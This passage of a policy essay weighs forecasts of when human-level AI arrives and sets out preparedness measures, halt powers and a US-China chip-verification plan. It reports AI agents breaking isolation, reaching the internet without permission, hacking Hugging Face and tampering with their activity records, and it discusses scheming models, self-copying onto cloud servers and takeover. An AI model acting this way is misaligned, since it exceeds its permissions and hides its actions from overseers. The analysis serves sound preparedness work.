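3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. That raises her estimate to about ten times.

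Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra says that if the speed-up grows as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Erdil doubts that the process can go that far on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a feedback loop in software alone will deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. If he is right, the supply of chips will keep takeoff slow. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because it covers one company for about a year and the question is whether the acceleration will continue.

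People who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate so far, though only over a short period. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances the companies promised in six months took six to eighteen. These results are a reason to give less weight to the expert panel's forecast of 2050. But forecasting 2045 takes different skills from forecasting next year's models, and a review by 80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found none of the five groups of forecasters it examined especially reliable.

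METR's report surprised even the forecasters with short timelines. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They brought their dates forward in response. A miss that large is also a reason to trust the model less, which would widen the range of plausible dates in both directions.

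### The split in 1973

For more than fifty years, experts have disagreed about when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser traces the earliest expert survey to 1973, when Donald Michie questioned British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Almost all of them thought human-level computing would take 20 years, 50 years or longer, in roughly equal numbers. Those answers are close to the three periods used here.

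In 1973, some forecasters expected human-level AI within 20 years and others expected it in 50. The first group was wrong, because 1993 passed without it. The 50-year forecast looks good in hindsight, since it pointed to 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. But nobody in 1973 could have known which group to believe. A government that planned only for 1993 would have wasted its effort, and one that ruled out the 2020s would have been unprepared.

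Muehlhauser also noticed that the median forecast had been moving back by about a year every year, so it was always between 10 and 50 years away. He suspected that people give such answers when they have no idea, because ten years feels like the soonest respectable answer and anything over fifty sounds overconfident. The pattern has since broken, and the forecast time remaining has been shrinking by much more than a year each year. The earlier pattern is still a good reason not to treat an expert's "about 25 years" as a measurement.

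### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues, for two reasons, that planners should stop trying to pick the right camp and instead spread their probabilities over many years. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

Planners have two reasons to use a wide range of dates. The first is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that equally able experts are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although between equals that happens half the time. The second is that the experts' own ranges are wide. In March, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for top-expert-dominating AI, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines an official hearing this and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will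 happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers that a better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when new evidence arrives, because experts who have taken it into account are better informed than those who haven't. Ord published his distribution eight months before METR's report, so a planner could reasonably shift some probability to earlier dates. But Kokotajlo's forecast has changed so much in one year that treating his latest one as final would be rash.

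Ord's three figures can be converted into the three periods with some interpolation. Counting from 2026, he gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. The chance of arrival by 2046 is therefore the chance within 20 years, which lies between the last two. His curve is steep at first and then has a long tail, so it is reasonable to assume that each doubling of the waiting time after 2038 adds the same probability:

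- From 12 years to 100 years is about 3.06 doublings, and they share 40 percentage points, or about 13 points each.
- From 12 years to 20 years is about 0.74 of a doubling, which adds about 10 points.
- The chance of arrival by 2046 is then about 50% + 10% = 60%.

That leaves 30% for 2046 to 2126 and 10% for later or never. These are approximations, not Ord's own figures. A straight line between 2038 and 2126 would give 54% for the first period instead of 60%. Ord states a 20% chance within five years, while the doubling method gives about 25%, so errors of around five points are likely. His threshold is also high, and AI that only matches people at office work could well come sooner.

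Kokotajlo's March distribution would raise the 60% to more than 80%, while the expert panel's median of 2050 implies a little under 50%. But all these forecasts give the first period a large share of the probability, and none makes the later periods negligible. A plan that works only if human-level AI arrives before 2046, or only if it arrives later, is a bad plan on any of them.

### A convenient date, or no date at all

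Ord warns officials against using the uncertainty to pick whichever date is most convenient, on the grounds that some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too. A finance ministry would do the same if it chose the expert panel's date of 2050 because it makes this year's budget easier.

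The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord argues that clear warning is likely to come late, so waiting means choosing the blunt, knee-jerk measures that a government can still take at the last moment.

In Ord's example, the mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away. Mowshowitz similarly considers an AI plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. He says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

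### Probability and leverage

To divide money and staff between possible arrival dates for human-level AI, a planner needs to estimate how likely each date is and how much good the effort would do if AI arrived then, which is called leverage. The expected value of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by its leverage. An unlikely date can therefore deserve more effort than a likely one if its leverage is high enough.

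Ord argues for hedging against early arrival because society is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and charities should give it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, because they may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early date, neglecting projects that take years to produce results.

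Some people conclude that early arrival must be where effort counts most, since it is both more neglected and more dangerous. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that it depends on the kind of work. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development:

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. The world looks much as it does now, and takeoff is probably very fast.
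- **2035.** AI at today's level has had most of a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it.
- **2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the chance that AI systems seize control from people. It equals that reduction multiplied by how good the future would be if people stayed in control. *Trajectory impact* comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

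The multiplication matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if the world that survives is bad. To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming no AI takeover, as the product of four probabilities. Each cell below lists Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
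| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They don't lock in mistakes or fail to strike bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill, so they estimate that the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. They think 2045 is worse than 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would probably have more influence by then.

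MacAskill and Taylor conclude from these ratios that somebody working to prevent a takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by 30–50% more than in 2035. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition, because such people would be scarce if AI came soon. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should aim closer to 2035. For trajectory work, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour later dates such as 2045, when they think people are more likely to have avoided a takeover.

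Taylor and MacAskill call their estimates very rough. They published them as a research note, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions, and thought that redoing the exercise on another day could easily put 2027 on top. They name extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of an early date, but the row for it differs by only four to six points between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gap comes from the two rows below, on values and mistakes, which are the hardest to judge. Those two rows alone make 2035 better than 2027 by 25% in Taylor's estimates and 47% in MacAskill's, and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last one. Taylor's four figures for 2045 also multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, which would cut 2035's advantage over 2045 in her estimates from a factor of 1.93 to about 1.75.

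Nobody should use their numbers to set a budget, but the method is still useful because it makes planners ask what their work would be worth if everything else went as expected.

### One allocation, worked through

Suppose a research institute has one new safety team and has to choose which arrival date to prepare it for. *Early* means that full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2030, and *later* means that it comes between 2031 and 2040. Assume that the team would cut the risk of a takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the early case and by 1 point in the later case. Those figures are far too high for any real team, but only their ratio affects the choice. Using Taylor's values for the future, the team's leverage is:

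- early: 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.315
- later: 1 × 0.27 = 0.27

Early work has more leverage, but the institute still has to multiply the leverage in each case by that case's probability. Ord's distribution, interpolated as before, gives about 20% to the early case and 35% to the later one. His threshold is slightly different, but his distribution is adequate for an illustration. The table keeps the later case at 35% and changes only the chance of early arrival.

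| Chance of early arrival | Expected value of early work | Expected value of later work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 | Later |
| 30% | 0.095 | 0.095 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.158 | 0.095 | Early |

The better choice therefore changes at 30%. Someone who accepted Ord's 20% in March and moved to 35% after reading METR's report in November should have switched the team to early work. Using MacAskill's values instead of Taylor's raises the threshold to about 36%, in which case that person should have left the team where it was.

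A funder's situation is different. Suppose that money spent in a hurry would cut the risk by only half a point if human-level AI arrived early and by 1 point if it arrived later. The funder should then plan for early arrival only if it is at least about two and a half times as likely as later arrival. Even a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 wouldn't be enough if there were a 35% chance of arrival in the following decade.

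The table concerns a single team, which is why the choice looks all-or-nothing. A government department with 100 people can split them between the two jobs, and it faces diminishing returns, since the fiftieth person on an emergency plan adds less than the fifth. If each doubling of staff adds the same benefit, the department should divide its people in proportion to the two jobs' expected values. With a 20% chance of early arrival, 40 people should work on the early case and 60 on the later one. With a 50% chance, the split should be about 63 and 37. A department that is unsure which probability is right can start before resolving the question, because at least 37 people belong on each job either way.

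### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on early arrival, even though he accepts that the probabilities should cover a wide range of years. He gives three reasons.

The first is that work on early arrival has more leverage. Early arrival is more neglected and, he thinks, riskier, so most kinds of work can reduce risk more. It is also easier to prepare for, because less will have changed and people reason better about concrete, near-term situations. The second is probability. He puts the chance of fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and says that deferring to other experts wouldn't change his estimates much. The third is that work aimed at early arrival is still quite useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI comes soon.

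On the second point, the worked example supports him. If early arrival has a 50% chance, all later dates together have at most 50%, so on Taylor's values early work is the best choice for the safety team however the rest is divided. The events of November also make his numbers look less extreme than when he gave them. But they are his own estimates, and Erdil, who knows the same field, gives a much lower chance of fast progress.

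The argument about transfer is the most useful one for a planner because it holds even for someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely. A test for dangerous behaviour built for 2027 will probably need changes by 2035, but it will still have some use, and the researchers who built it will know more. By contrast, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate won't be ready if human-level AI arrives in 2028.

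Betting on early arrival has limits, though, because it can leave the world worse placed if powerful AI arrives later. One reader objected that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, arguing that if powerful AI is coming soon anyway, the responsible thing is to get to the front and build it carefully. Ord adds that people who expect powerful AI soon are more willing to compromise with whoever is in power now, and to make claims that will discredit them if nothing has happened by 2035.

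Greenblatt mostly agrees with MacAskill and Taylor about safety research. They all think that skilled people who can start now should probably prepare for early arrival. They disagree mainly about funders and about work to improve the long-run future. Greenblatt concedes that his conclusion would weaken if a large share of effort should go to long-run work and if such work has more leverage at later dates. He doubts both, but says he is very uncertain.

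His advice is therefore good for most AI safety researchers but a poor rule for a government. A government employs people with many different skills, and a pensions lawyer can't switch to testing AI models. It also controls some of the safeguards that take longest to put in place, such as laws and treaties. If a government puts everybody on the emergency plan and human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, it will still have the plan, but it will have lost four years of work on these slower safeguards.

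## What would a plan for arrival within 20 years contain?

A plan for arrival by 2046 needs two parts, because some safeguards take much longer to build than others. The first part covers arrival by the end of 2031 and can contain only measures that companies and governments can carry out with the people, laws and techniques they already have. The second covers arrival between 2032 and 2046 and can add institutions that take most of a decade to set up.

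### Hobbhahn's challenge

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked AI companies what they should do if they believe they will build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. He called the existing answers insufficient for the stakes. He wanted the companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out anything secret, so that governments, academics and the public could criticise them.

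He thought any such plan had to meet two conditions, and that the default outcome was catastrophic otherwise:

- **The model is secure against theft.** A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, Hobbhahn wants security at the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers.
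- **The first AI that greatly speeds up research isn't successfully scheming.** Scheming means secretly pursuing aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. Developers would probably use this system to make its successors safe, so they need to be able to trust its work.

Hobbhahn deliberately assumed no breakthrough in safety research, no major treaty, no big new law in the United States or Britain, and no change in how AI systems basically work. This is the right approach for a short timeline, because a plan that depends on a breakthrough by 2028 fails if the breakthrough doesn't come. He acknowledged the limits of his own suggestions, comparing them to fitting brakes to a car before anyone has considered airbags. He also noticed an inconsistency in them, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay for expensive precautions.

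Both conditions concern what happens inside an AI company. A company could meet them even if its country had no way to deal with an accident at a less careful competitor.

### What could be ready by 2031

OpenAI had such an accident in July 2026, as described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). About 1,200 of the company's internal AI agents were working on hacking exercises, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

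These agents were running inside OpenAI, so a rule requiring tests only before public release wouldn't have covered them. Chan and colleagues, who include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a powerful model internally. They also suggest stationing auditors inside some companies, as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. This accident happened during a test, so where tests are run also matters. Chan and colleagues propose running some tests on networks with no outside connection.

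Reporting AI accidents is a start. California, New York and the European Union now require it, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. But the group adds that "reporting is not response", since somebody also has to receive the reports and be able to act on them.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would be in charge, whom it would consult, and what legal power would let it order the cloud company to shut the model down.

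Mengesha and colleagues turned this into a method. They considered loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks, and created eight scenarios for each threat by varying three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities on whether each would help in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. In the vast majority of cases, the government couldn't use the capability in time unless it had prepared. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. These figures are only illustrative, because each capability received at most two ratings and most weren't rated at all.

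The plan would probably need to include the legal power to halt a system. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports that members of Britain's House of Lords want the government to have emergency powers of this kind. Chan and colleagues propose a narrower measure, arranging with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. A narrow power is easier to use because pausing one research run doesn't cut off all the company's customers.

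The objection in Kelly's headline is that British firms depend too much on foreign technology. That dependence limits a halt power, because a British minister has no authority over a data centre in Texas. The minister could block the service within Britain, but if hospitals relied on it to schedule operations, blocking it would cause a second emergency. A government can therefore use its halt power freely only if essential services can run without the system it wants to halt.

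Much of the work of keeping services running doesn't depend on any theory of AI. In December 2024, MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, rehearsed a long cyber war affecting energy, water, transport and communications. More than 200 people from 70 organisations took part. One of them said afterwards, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." Operators had planned to restore their systems once an incident ended. They also need to know how to ration scarce staff and equipment for weeks, and how to communicate if the usual networks are down. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* describes a planning template that operators can fill in for their own service.

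Some protections take so long to build that work on them has to start before the danger is clear. An article in Lawfare contrasts software with biology. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, it gave software makers private access first, and they may have needed only a few weeks to fix the flaws the model found. Vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take far longer. If AI makes engineered pathogens easier to produce in 2029, the masks and laboratories will have to be in place by then.

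### Who would be in charge

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommend that the United States build the capacity to notice new dangers, change policy quickly and respond to accidents. Under their plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, would become the lead agency on AI risk, with enough funding for the role. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group to prepare contingency plans. Cyber emergency teams would revise their playbooks with the AI companies, rehearse with them regularly and review each accident.

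CNAS would begin with voluntary cooperation, but it wants officials to draft a scheme for compulsory testing and information sharing in case cooperation fails. The scheme is close to the kind of prepared action a working plan would contain, but it still needs a trigger, such as a company refusing a test.

The proposal is politically shrewd. CNAS presents preparation as a way to protect AI progress, because an accident could set AI back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades. A government that wants AI to advance quickly can accept that argument without agreeing that AI might take over.

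The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gathered about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. They disagreed about timelines and about what AGI means. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they still converged on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that would be worthwhile whatever the date. FAS drew six policy options from the discussion:

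- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and agree on signposts that show it is getting close;
- build the government's own capacity to test models;
- plan and rehearse for misuse, loss of control and military escalation;
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report problems;
- create a coordination hub for the whole government;
- work with allies, especially those that make chips and the equipment for them.

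Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The wartime atomic bomb project was secret, centralised and run by the government, while private companies around the world are developing AI.

The two documents agree on most of this but differ on who should coordinate. CNAS would give the job to an existing testing body, while FAS proposes a separate hub modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. For arrival by 2031, CNAS's option is better, because expanding an agency is usually quicker than creating one. The counterterrorism centre was created in 2004, three years after the September 11 attacks. A separate hub makes more sense for the 2030s, when the work may be too broad for a body whose expertise is in testing.

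"No regrets" is too generous a name for the list, because a new hub would compete for the few officials who understand AI. Mengesha and colleagues use a stricter test, counting the scenarios in which a capability clearly helps without serious side effects. In their pilot, mobilizing the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out on top under almost every ranking method. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept.

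Whoever is in charge needs to practice handling an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers during such a crisis. Exercises like this are cheap, and a government can repeat them as the technology changes.

### Why the 2030s need their own plan

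*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), argues for preparing for the following decade. It concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

1. AI already matches people on a growing range of demanding tasks, though it fails at some easier ones. In 2025 it could do hours of a junior programmer's work but couldn't reliably run a small vending machine business.
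2. Forecasts have moved closer. One review that Negele and colleagues cite supports treating 3 to 15 years as a live possibility. An older review from 2023 shows how much the method matters: mathematical models gave an 8% chance by 2030, while forecasters' own judgements gave about 25%.
3. Nothing seems certain to stop progress first. Computing power for training was growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together these come to roughly 14 times a year, which the authors put at 15.

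In the third and most original step, Negele and colleagues looked for bottlenecks and found several candidates. Companies were running out of good text from the internet, but models had begun to learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire capacity, but companies were reviving nuclear plants and bringing in mobile gas generators.

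Failing to find an obstacle doesn't show that AGI is likely, and the paper claims only that it is plausible enough for European governments to plan for. The evidence since then points to the early end of the paper's range. Its extrapolation had AI succeeding at half of month-long software tasks by 2031. Less than a year later, Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

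### Institutions that take a decade

Europe, the RAND Europe report argues, should begin with another report. The president of the European Commission would appoint a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, who would deliver an "AGI Preparedness Report" to Europe's heads of government within six months. It would cover three questions:

- **How can Europe benefit economically without losing its independence?** This includes deciding which uses, such as defence, need AI under full European control, and whether Europe should build leading models itself.
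- **How can institutions and societies cope with rapid change?** The report would consider what should trigger faster decisions, such as AI that works alone on month-long tasks or causes widespread job losses. It would also include a contingency plan for very early arrival and ways to avoid waste if AGI comes late.
- **How can Europe help keep the world stable?** One possibility is to develop technology that lets the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

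Negele and colleagues want a report first because mistakes would have serious consequences, the subject affects many areas of policy, and technical changes could make a hasty decision obsolete. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They acknowledge that a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations, or 11.2%. Six months of study is reasonable if AGI arrives in 2036, but if it arrives in 2029, the emergency measures should begin without waiting for the study to finish.

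Institutions still have to be built after a report proposes them, and each kind is slow to build for its own reason. Auditors need a legal right to enter companies, agreed standards to audit against, and several years of experience. Licensing requires a regulator that can refuse a licence. Singapore has passed a licensing law for data centres, according to Lee Li Ying (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, and the regulator can fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. The law covers security, resilience and energy use, not what a model does. But a regulator that already licenses the building can much more easily order a workload to stop.

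Liability law determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Lawmakers don't have to predict every use, because the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves. But such laws may not be enacted. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Liability also does little to deter a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets, so it complements licensing but can't replace it.

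International verification would probably take the longest to develop. Countries would need a way to check what is happening in each other's data centres without exposing commercial or military secrets. The Future Society says that no US agency can yet verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Both an agreement to delay AI and a more modest one to report dangerous accidents would depend on such checks.

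### What can be left to later AI

Much of this work might seem unnecessary if superintelligence is coming. On that view, only making AI safe needs attention now, because a superintelligence with dangerous aims will take over and the other problems won't matter, while one with good aims can solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept part of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, since the technology will probably arrive late in the transition. But they identify several kinds of problem that people have to deal with first.

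Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them exists. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later, wiser system couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control that system too.

Other solutions have a deadline. Treaties take years to negotiate even with excellent advice. Officials need time to learn, and a politician elected in 2028 may still be in office when superintelligence arrives. Countries need to agree to share power before anyone knows who will win the race. If the United States and China each think they might win, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. That gives both a reason to promise to share, but only until one of them has won.

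The last group of problems concerns whether people will use good advice when AI can give it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials who work on sensitive matters in Washington or London can't easily use the best public models. Governments can fix that now by changing procurement rules and training staff. Developers also need to decide in advance how an AI should behave in a constitutional crisis, for example if a president gives it an order that may be illegal.

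This sorting works better for research than for institutions. An AI might draft a licensing law in an afternoon, but the legislature would still have to pass it and the regulator would still have to win a court case. The safest tasks to postpone are those that consist mainly of thinking and whose results don't need anyone's consent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a trigger that would mark the start of very rapid progress, because a series of modest advances may never feel like an emergency. Their example is AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August doesn't measure quite the same thing, but if a government adopted this trigger, it might soon be met.

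### Eight measures and three arrival dates

The table assumes that work starts in December 2026 and that human-level AI arrives at the start of the year shown. The seven-year lead time for legislation is based on the EU's AI Act. The other lead times and all the ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Lead time | Responsible body | Trigger | 2029 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing models against theft | 1–3 years | AI companies, with security agencies | AI does a quarter of a company's AI research | High if work starts now | High | High if upgraded |
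| Outside tests before internal use | 6–18 months | Government testing body | A company trains a model stronger than its last | High | High | Medium; needs new tests |
| Accident reports linked to a response team | 6–12 months | One lead agency | A model acts outside its permitted limits | High | High | High |
| Legal power to halt a system | 1–3 years | A minister, subject to a court | The operator can't or won't contain a dangerous system | High if law passes by 2028 | High | High |
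| Backups for essential services | 1–5 years | Service operators and their regulators | An AI service fails or the government halts it | Medium | High | High |
| Audit, licensing and liability law | About 7 years | Legislature, then a regulator | A company plans a model above a set ability | Very low | High | High if revised |
| Public staff who understand AI | 2–10 years | Civil service | AI does half of AI researchers' work; extra staff move to the response team | Low | High | High |
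| International verification | 10 years or more | Several governments | An agreement takes effect | Very low | Medium | High |

If human-level AI arrives at the start of 2029, there are 25 months left, and almost all the benefit comes from the first five rows. Accident reporting and outside tests should come first because they are quick and would also help if it arrived later. Security measures need to start before governments agree on the trigger for them, because Anthropic appears to have reached it already.

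The slow measures are urgent for a different reason, which is how long they take. For a law that takes seven years to be ready by the start of 2036, work on it has to begin by the start of 2029. Work on a verification system that takes ten years should have begun in January 2026. Even someone who is certain that human-level AI won't arrive before 2036 has little time to spare on the measures in the last three rows.

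### Emergency powers in the wrong hands

A power to halt dangerous AI could also help a government to hurt its opponents. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. In October 2026, the British government proposed a clause on inspecting and testing AI companies anywhere in the world. Elle Smith objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the clause would give ministers "very broad discretion". Powers meant to be temporary can also last. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and then put several of the powers into ordinary law.

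A government could respond by choosing only measures that are hard to abuse. Mengesha and colleagues include such a rule, which admits a capability only if using it requires money and effort from the state and doesn't endanger anyone else. Rehearsals, trained staff and backups for essential services would probably pass. But in the pilot, containing a deployed system ranked highest when only decisive measures counted, and the additional capabilities required only in the very worst scenarios were all forms of containment too. A government that gave up the halt power would therefore be weakest in the most severe scenarios.

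It is better to have the power and limit it in advance. The law could require each order to name a particular system and to expire after two weeks unless a court renews it. The same trigger could apply to every company and to the government's own AI, and technical staff outside the minister's control could confirm that it had been met. In a fast emergency, the minister could act first and go to court within two days. These limits would slow the response somewhat, but a government with no such law would probably improvise in a crisis, with even fewer limits.

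MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about ignorance is a strong reason to write the limits now. No party or company yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, so almost everyone has an interest in restraining whoever does. Agreement on the limits will be harder to reach once the likely winners are known.

Legal limits do little against people who are prepared to ignore the courts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led project to build AGI should have a detailed plan for responding to a coup by its own leaders, possibly including an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The people who carry out that plan can't be under those leaders' command.

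## Should governments try to set the date?

The measures in the previous section prepare for human-level AI whenever it arrives, but governments can also try to change the date. Companies need enormous numbers of chips to train the most powerful models, and only a few factories can make them, so governments could try to delay human-level AI by restricting the supply. A delay would allow more time to put slow safeguards, such as licensing laws, in place.

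The most detailed proposal for gaining time is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four others and published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a course it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that anyone will take it. In the Plan A scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### How Plan A would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo adds detail in a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan runs roughly as follows:

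1. **The deal.** In 2029 the two governments agree to ban runaway AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Training stops for about six months while they set up monitoring. Other countries with large AI programmes or chip industries join over the next year or two.
2. **Counting the chips.** Both governments declare their AI chips and trace the rest through sales records. Inspectors in the factories follow every new chip to its destination.
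3. **Inspected data centres.** The chips go to licensed sites that the other country can audit. Engineers modify existing data centres so that they can serve customers but can't train large models.
4. **Public research.** Companies publish how they train their models, along with running logs of what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private, and the model weights stay secret.
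5. **A slow climb.** Each country regulates its own companies. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when everyone stops at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, shut inside secure data centres, then work on making superintelligence safe. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause continues.

Inspection could start without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Kokotajlo's crudest version is to switch the machines off and send people to check that they are cold. That would be very expensive, because idle chips earn nothing. He estimates that a crash programme could get monitored data centres running in 6 to 18 months, with initial hardware costing a few billion dollars. The previous section allows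 ten years or more for verification because it includes the time governments would need to agree on it.

### Catching cheats

A company could cheat inside a declared data centre. If an auditor visited only once a month, the company could work unobserved for a month between visits, so Kokotajlo wants public logs that rival companies and foreign governments can read immediately.

A government could also hide chips. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a case in which China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric dam. An estimate quoted in a discussion of the paper is that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He reports that a project using the rest would need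 more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion (a very fast takeoff). Inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip, as long as the open projects stay ahead of any hidden one.

These percentages come from the paper's own model and assume that the United States does its part competently. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is an 80% interval, so the hidden share could be larger. Smuggling adds a problem that inspectors can't easily solve, because the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. If it doesn't, it couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted to.

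Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a small secret project could still succeed. He argues that if hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres that companies already run could do it in months, which would make the present situation even more dangerous than he thinks.

### If the deal breaks down

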